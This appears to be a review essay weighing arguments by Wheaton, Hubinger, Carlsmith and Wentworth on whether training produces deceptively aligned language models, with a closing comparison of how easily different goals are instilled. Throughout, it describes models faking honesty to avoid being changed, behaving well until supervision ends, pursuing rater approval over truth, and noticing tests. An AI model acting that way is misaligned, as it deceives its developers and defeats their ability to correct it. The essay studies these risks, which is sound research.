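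The model's understanding can be imperfect. Suppose the chatbot pursues a flawed idea of honesty that allows it to leave out bad news. It has no better idea of what its developers want, so it can't pretend to share their goal while pursuing a different one. When an answer that omits bad news scores badly, training corrects the idea. A chatbot that wanted only to increase its number of users, and knew that its developers wanted honesty, could start faking honesty immediately.

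Wheaton adds that long-term goals are hard for a model to acquire by accident. Gradient descent makes small changes that improve performance on the current examples. A slightly more long-term goal doesn't help unless the model can already see a reason to deceive, and slightly more awareness of training doesn't help unless the model already has a long-term goal.

Pretraining does come before fine-tuning, but it is less certain that a model that understands a goal will adopt it. RoBERTa models pretrained on a billion words could learn all the linguistic features in Warstadt and colleagues' tests, but they still mostly followed surface features when the data were ambiguous. Pretraining had already supplied those surface features, so fine-tuning did not have to build a substitute for the linguistic ones.

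Wheaton's argument assumes that the training data include cases where the intended goal and its rivals call for different behaviour. Experiments suggest that such cases matter. In Baines and colleagues' trading task, examples where the motives conflicted made up 2 per cent of the data, and they were enough to overturn a motive that earlier documents had established. But those examples explain the result, and would do so whichever motive the model had learned about first.

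Commenters on Wheaton's essays objected, among other things, that a model can represent a goal accurately in its picture of the world while the part that chooses actions uses something else. There is now evidence for such a gap. Baines and colleagues' model kept endorsing the charter after it had stopped following it, and in Sam and colleagues' study, the models that most clearly distinguished safe from harmful text were not the safest.

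Another objection is that developers may intend one goal but reward another. Raters have biases, so a model that understands its training thoroughly might aim for high ratings instead of truth. Wheaton treats a model that pursues reward directly as a separate danger and excludes it from the estimate. The estimate could therefore be correct even if the chatbot learned to please its raters.

The most far-reaching objection is that fine-tuning might only need to combine patterns the model already learned in pretraining. Human text is full of people who make long-term plans, lie, and pretend to be more loyal to their employers than they are, and a model has to learn these patterns to predict the text. One commenter estimated at least an 80 per cent chance per training run that something like deceptive alignment would arise early in RLHF as a plausible account of the assistant's motives. The commenter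 left open whether further training would strengthen or weaken it.

Later evidence partly supports this objection. Directions for malice and sycophancy form very early in OLMo-3's pretraining, and removing most text about AI from the pretraining data made Tice and colleagues' model choose misaligned actions less often. A pretrained model evidently draws on what it has read about AI systems when it takes the role of one. But a model can portray a schemer without having a long-term goal of its own, and none of these experiments found a pretrained model pursuing such a goal.

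Wheaton also argued that pretraining would not make a model situationally aware, because knowing that it is a model does not help it predict internet text. This argument looks weaker now that pretraining text contains a great deal about language models and how developers train them. By 2025, some released models were also writing in their reasoning that a scenario was probably a test. Those models had been through post-training, so their remarks do not show whether the awareness arose in pretraining or later. Still, the remarks suggest that developers cannot count on a model remaining unaware of its situation while fine-tuning shapes its goals.

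An argument that deceptive alignment is very unlikely because it requires several unlikely developments depends on each of them being unlikely. Suppose it required two independent developments, each with a 9 per cent chance. The chance of both would be 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.8 per cent. If pretraining made one of them nearly certain, the chance of both would rise to about 9 per cent. These figures are illustrative, as nobody has measured the real probabilities.

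### When a model learns that it is in training

Hubinger accepts much of the same sequence but considers deceptive alignment the default outcome. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, compares three kinds of model that would all behave perfectly in training. For the chatbot, they would be:

| Kind of model | Why it gives true answers in training |
| --- | --- |
| Internally aligned | It values truth for its own sake |
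| Corrigibly aligned | It wants whatever its developers want, and has worked out that they want truth |
| Deceptively aligned | It wants something else, and gives true answers to avoid being changed |

To become internally aligned, a model would have to perfect its goal before it learned much about its own training. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely for any complex goal. Early in training, a rough substitute for the goal earns nearly as much reward as the goal itself, so improving the substitute brings little benefit, far less than learning about the world does. The model therefore learns about the world, including what the developers want, before its goal is perfected.

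Training can close this gap by pointing the model at its own understanding of what the developers want, which would make it corrigibly aligned. Hubinger doubts that this is easy, because many slightly different pointers fit the early data. A duckling that follows the first creature it sees will usually follow its mother, but not if a human hatched the egg. Similarly, a model might learn to do what the person typing or a particular executive wants. The alternative is a model that keeps its substitute goal and uses its knowledge of the developers' wishes to behave well as long as that serves the goal.

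Hubinger and Wheaton both expect a model to understand the intended goal before it has perfected a goal of its own, but they reach opposite conclusions. Their conclusions depend on whether the model is already pursuing something else when its understanding improves. It is natural to assume that it is for an agent like those in CoinRun, which learns from reward from the start, but less natural for a language model that only predicts text for most of its training. Hubinger grants that a model trained only to predict text may not become deceptive, because prediction is a simple objective, but expects the problem to return when fine-tuning introduces a complex one.

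These arguments assume considerable path dependence. Hubinger finds evidence on both sides. Copies of BERT that researchers fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalised in completely different ways, which suggests the path matters. But networks that learn arithmetic sometimes spend a long time on poor solutions and then converge on the exact algorithm, as if the path did not matter. In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

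*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes one extreme in which networks never delete the circuits they learn early, and another in which the order they learn circuits in makes no difference. Neither extreme fits the evidence. An early feature in a Pythia model lost most of its effect by the end of training, and the order of the training sentences changed how well Bruijns and colleagues' small transformers followed rules after fine-tuning.

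The essay also treats differences between training runs as a sign of path dependence. This test could mislead if models learn features in the same order in every run. Suppose every model learned about approval before truth, and this head start made them all favour approval. The finished models would be alike, so comparing them would suggest that the path had no effect. A researcher would have to change the order to see whether it mattered.

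In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith asks whether a model's goals form before or after it becomes aware of its situation. A model that acquires an unwanted long-term goal before it has this awareness has no reason to hide the goal. If developers give it opportunities to seek power, it will take them, and training can remove the goal by penalising it for doing so. Once the model knows about training, the same goal could motivate it to behave well until supervision ends.

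This would give developers a period in which to correct goals safely, but Carlsmith sees several obstacles to using it. Developers may not anticipate every unwanted goal they need to test for, and they may not know when a model becomes situationally aware. Pretraining on wide-ranging text may bring a model so close to situational awareness that little time remains afterward. Some goals may also form later, when a capable model reflects on its goals. Tice and colleagues' results fit the concern about pretraining, though they did not measure situational awareness. Developers could in principle measure the order, rather than guess it, by testing for situational awareness and long-term goals on the same series of checkpoints.

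Carlsmith also considers whether training could create a deceptive goal because deception earns more reward. By the time a model becomes aware of its situation, its goal will probably still be imperfect, and gradient descent will favour the nearest goal that earns full reward. Many long-term goals could motivate deception, so one of them might be nearby. But earlier training has pushed the model towards the intended goal, so that goal should be close too. For example, a chatbot with a slightly wrong idea of honesty may need only a small correction.

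Gradient descent might also be unable to reach a deceptive goal, because being slightly more inclined to deceive may bring no extra reward until the model can carry out the whole strategy. Evidence from reinforcement learning supports this doubt, since reward strengthens only behaviour that a model sometimes shows. But Abdulsalam and colleagues' model built a new strategy from familiar parts, so if pretraining supplies the parts of deception, gradient descent could reach a deceptive goal more easily than this argument suggests.

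Carlsmith notes that learning order doesn't matter if training eventually finds whichever kind of model it favours, regardless of where it began. Training might favour deceptive models because their goals can be simpler, or disfavour them because reasoning about when to deceive takes extra computation.

### Human values as an easy target

The most optimistic use of learning order starts from the idea that some concepts are natural for any system that predicts the world. Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, calls a concept a natural abstraction if it summarises whatever information about a thing is relevant far away from it. "Tree" is an example, because the fact that something is a tree affects things at a distance, while the exact position of each of its cells has almost no effect on them. Image networks with different designs and training data all seem to learn a simple internal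 representation of trees.

If human values are similar, a model will learn a simple representation of them in pretraining, and feedback about what people want will then lead it to use that representation. Wentworth gave the representation a 70 per cent chance of forming, but gave later training only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of using it successfully if it did form. Multiplying these gives 7 to 14 per cent, in line with Wentworth's overall estimate of about 10 per cent.

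Feedback is never a perfect record of human values. Wentworth hopes it will be accurate enough to point to the model's concept of human values, but too noisy for the model to learn how the raters produce their scores. Wentworth concedes that no amount of noise may meet both conditions.

The compression theory of Marty and colleagues can be used to estimate how long such a window might last. Suppose 2 per cent of the raters' scores are wrong, and a rule about what pleases the raters would predict every error. A model that uses only a rule about truth needs about 0.14 extra bits per score to describe the errors. If the rule about pleasing raters takes 1,000 more bits to state than the rule about truth, it gives the shorter description of the scores after about 7,000 of them. If the model already has a clear concept of approval, so that the rule takes only 10 more bits, it gives the shorter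 description after about 70 scores. If the errors are random, the rule about pleasing raters does not help to predict them, and the rule about truth still gives the shorter description.

A similar objection appears in the comments on *Alignment By Default*. A model that is very good at prediction will have a concept of human values, but it will also have concepts of what various groups say about values. If the feedback consists of what people say, the latter concepts will fit the feedback better. Smiles, presses of a reward button and even money in people's bank accounts may also track human values closely during training. Approval seems at least as natural a concept as truth, since predicting a conversation requires knowing what the listener would like to hear.

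Another commenter argued that natural abstractions could make deception more likely. If the intended goal is easy to represent, a model will learn an accurate representation of it, which a deceptive model needs as much as an honest one does.

Experiments give the argument mixed support. Wen and colleagues succeeded without external labels, which suggests that truth is a natural target in mathematics and for common misconceptions. But in Canavan and colleagues' tests, political leaning and agreement with a character competed with truth.

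For human values as a whole, the evidence is less encouraging. Reward models built on Llama and on Gemma ranked words about freedom and love differently even after identical training. The models may well share these concepts but give them different importance, and a developer who wants a model to act on human values needs to get both the concepts and their relative importance right. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) raises the related concern that human values are complex, while learning theory predicts that training will in some cases produce a simpler but less accurate solution instead of a complex and accurate one.

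Wentworth has since qualified the argument in replies to readers, explaining that the confident claim was about the things people value, such as trees and other people, and that values themselves might not be natural abstractions. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a later essay on disagreements with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Wentworth still thinks it more likely than not that AI systems will share most human concepts. But Wentworth does not expect ordinary training to reliably direct a model towards any of them, and hopes researchers will instead find the right concept inside a model and direct the model towards it.

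One reply to that essay is that human values might not be among the shared concepts. An AI system might well have the concept of an electron, because electrons are part of its environment. But how easy a concept is to understand depends partly on the mind, so a system with a very different mind might divide things up differently. On this view, human values are mostly concepts that depend on the mind. Language models learn from human descriptions of human minds, which should narrow the difference, but it is unclear by how much.

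A newer case for alignment by default relies on how models behave. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, agarriga argues that developers are largely succeeding at making language models try to do what people intend, and describes current models as nice and somewhat naive. This behaviour is evidence against the view that training usually produces arbitrary goals. It is weaker evidence about which goal produces the niceness, because aiming for truth and aiming for approval lead to the same answers in most conversations.

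### How easy would different goals be to instil?

Developers want models to have very different kinds of goals, but these arguments treat "the intended goal" as a single thing. The difficulty of instilling a goal could depend on its breadth (the range of situations in which it has to guide the model's choices), as well as on learning order and accessibility. A broad goal applies to more situations that the training data do not cover, so more rival goals can fit the data equally well.

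The table compares four goals. An entry marked "inference" has no direct experimental support. The other entries draw on experiments, though few of these tested the goal exactly as worded in the table.

| Goal | What learning order predicts | What accessibility predicts | What breadth predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse a listed kind of request | Easy, if the model learns to recognise the subject early (inference) | Easy: classifiers can read the difference between harmful and safe text | Easy: developers can cover most cases directly (inference) |
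| Have a helpful character | No clear prediction: opposite traits become detectable together | Easy: fine-tuning can strengthen existing traits | Moderate: traits can spread widely, but so can similar ones (inference) |
| Prefer truth to approval | No clear prediction: the order is unknown | Uncertain: agreement with a person can compete with truth | Hard: ordinary data contain few conflicts between them (inference) |
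| Promote long-term human welfare | Hard, if the model learns the concept late (inference) | Hard: simpler substitutes may be easier to extract (inference) | Very hard: feedback arrives long before the results (inference) |

All three considerations suggest that it should be easy to train a model to refuse a listed kind of request. The model may also lose this behavior easily, as Olmo 3's drop in refusals during preference training suggests.

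A helpful character has to guide far more behaviour, but a developer may not need to teach each situation separately. Training on bad medical advice and training on Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI each affected models' behaviour well beyond the subjects covered. However, training could strengthen a similar trait, such as flattery, because a helpful assistant and a flattering one give the same answer to most requests and the data may not distinguish them.

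Learning order is least informative about whether a model will come to value truth or approval. Developers can do more about the breadth of the training data, by adding cases in which a true answer disappoints the user. They would need such cases in many subjects, since a model could learn to be frank about business plans and still flatter people about their poetry.

Experiments are least informative about the goal of long-term human welfare. Raters can judge whether an answer sounds good for humanity, but not what it will lead to in fifty years, so training would reward the appearance of concern for the future. By Carlsmith's argument, a model that cares about the distant future in a slightly wrong way has the kind of goal that could motivate deception, so a small error in this goal could be more dangerous than one in a short-term goal.

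Learning order and breadth lead to the same prediction in most rows where both apply, so success or failure with those goals would not show which factor matters. A better test would use goals for which the two predictions differ. Researchers could teach a model to refuse requests about a narrow subject that it encountered only late in pretraining, and separately teach it a broad trait that formed early, such as kindness. They would use the same number of examples for each and match the two for extractability beforehand. If learning order matters more, the model should learn kindness more reliably, and if breadth matters more, it should learn the refusal more reliably.
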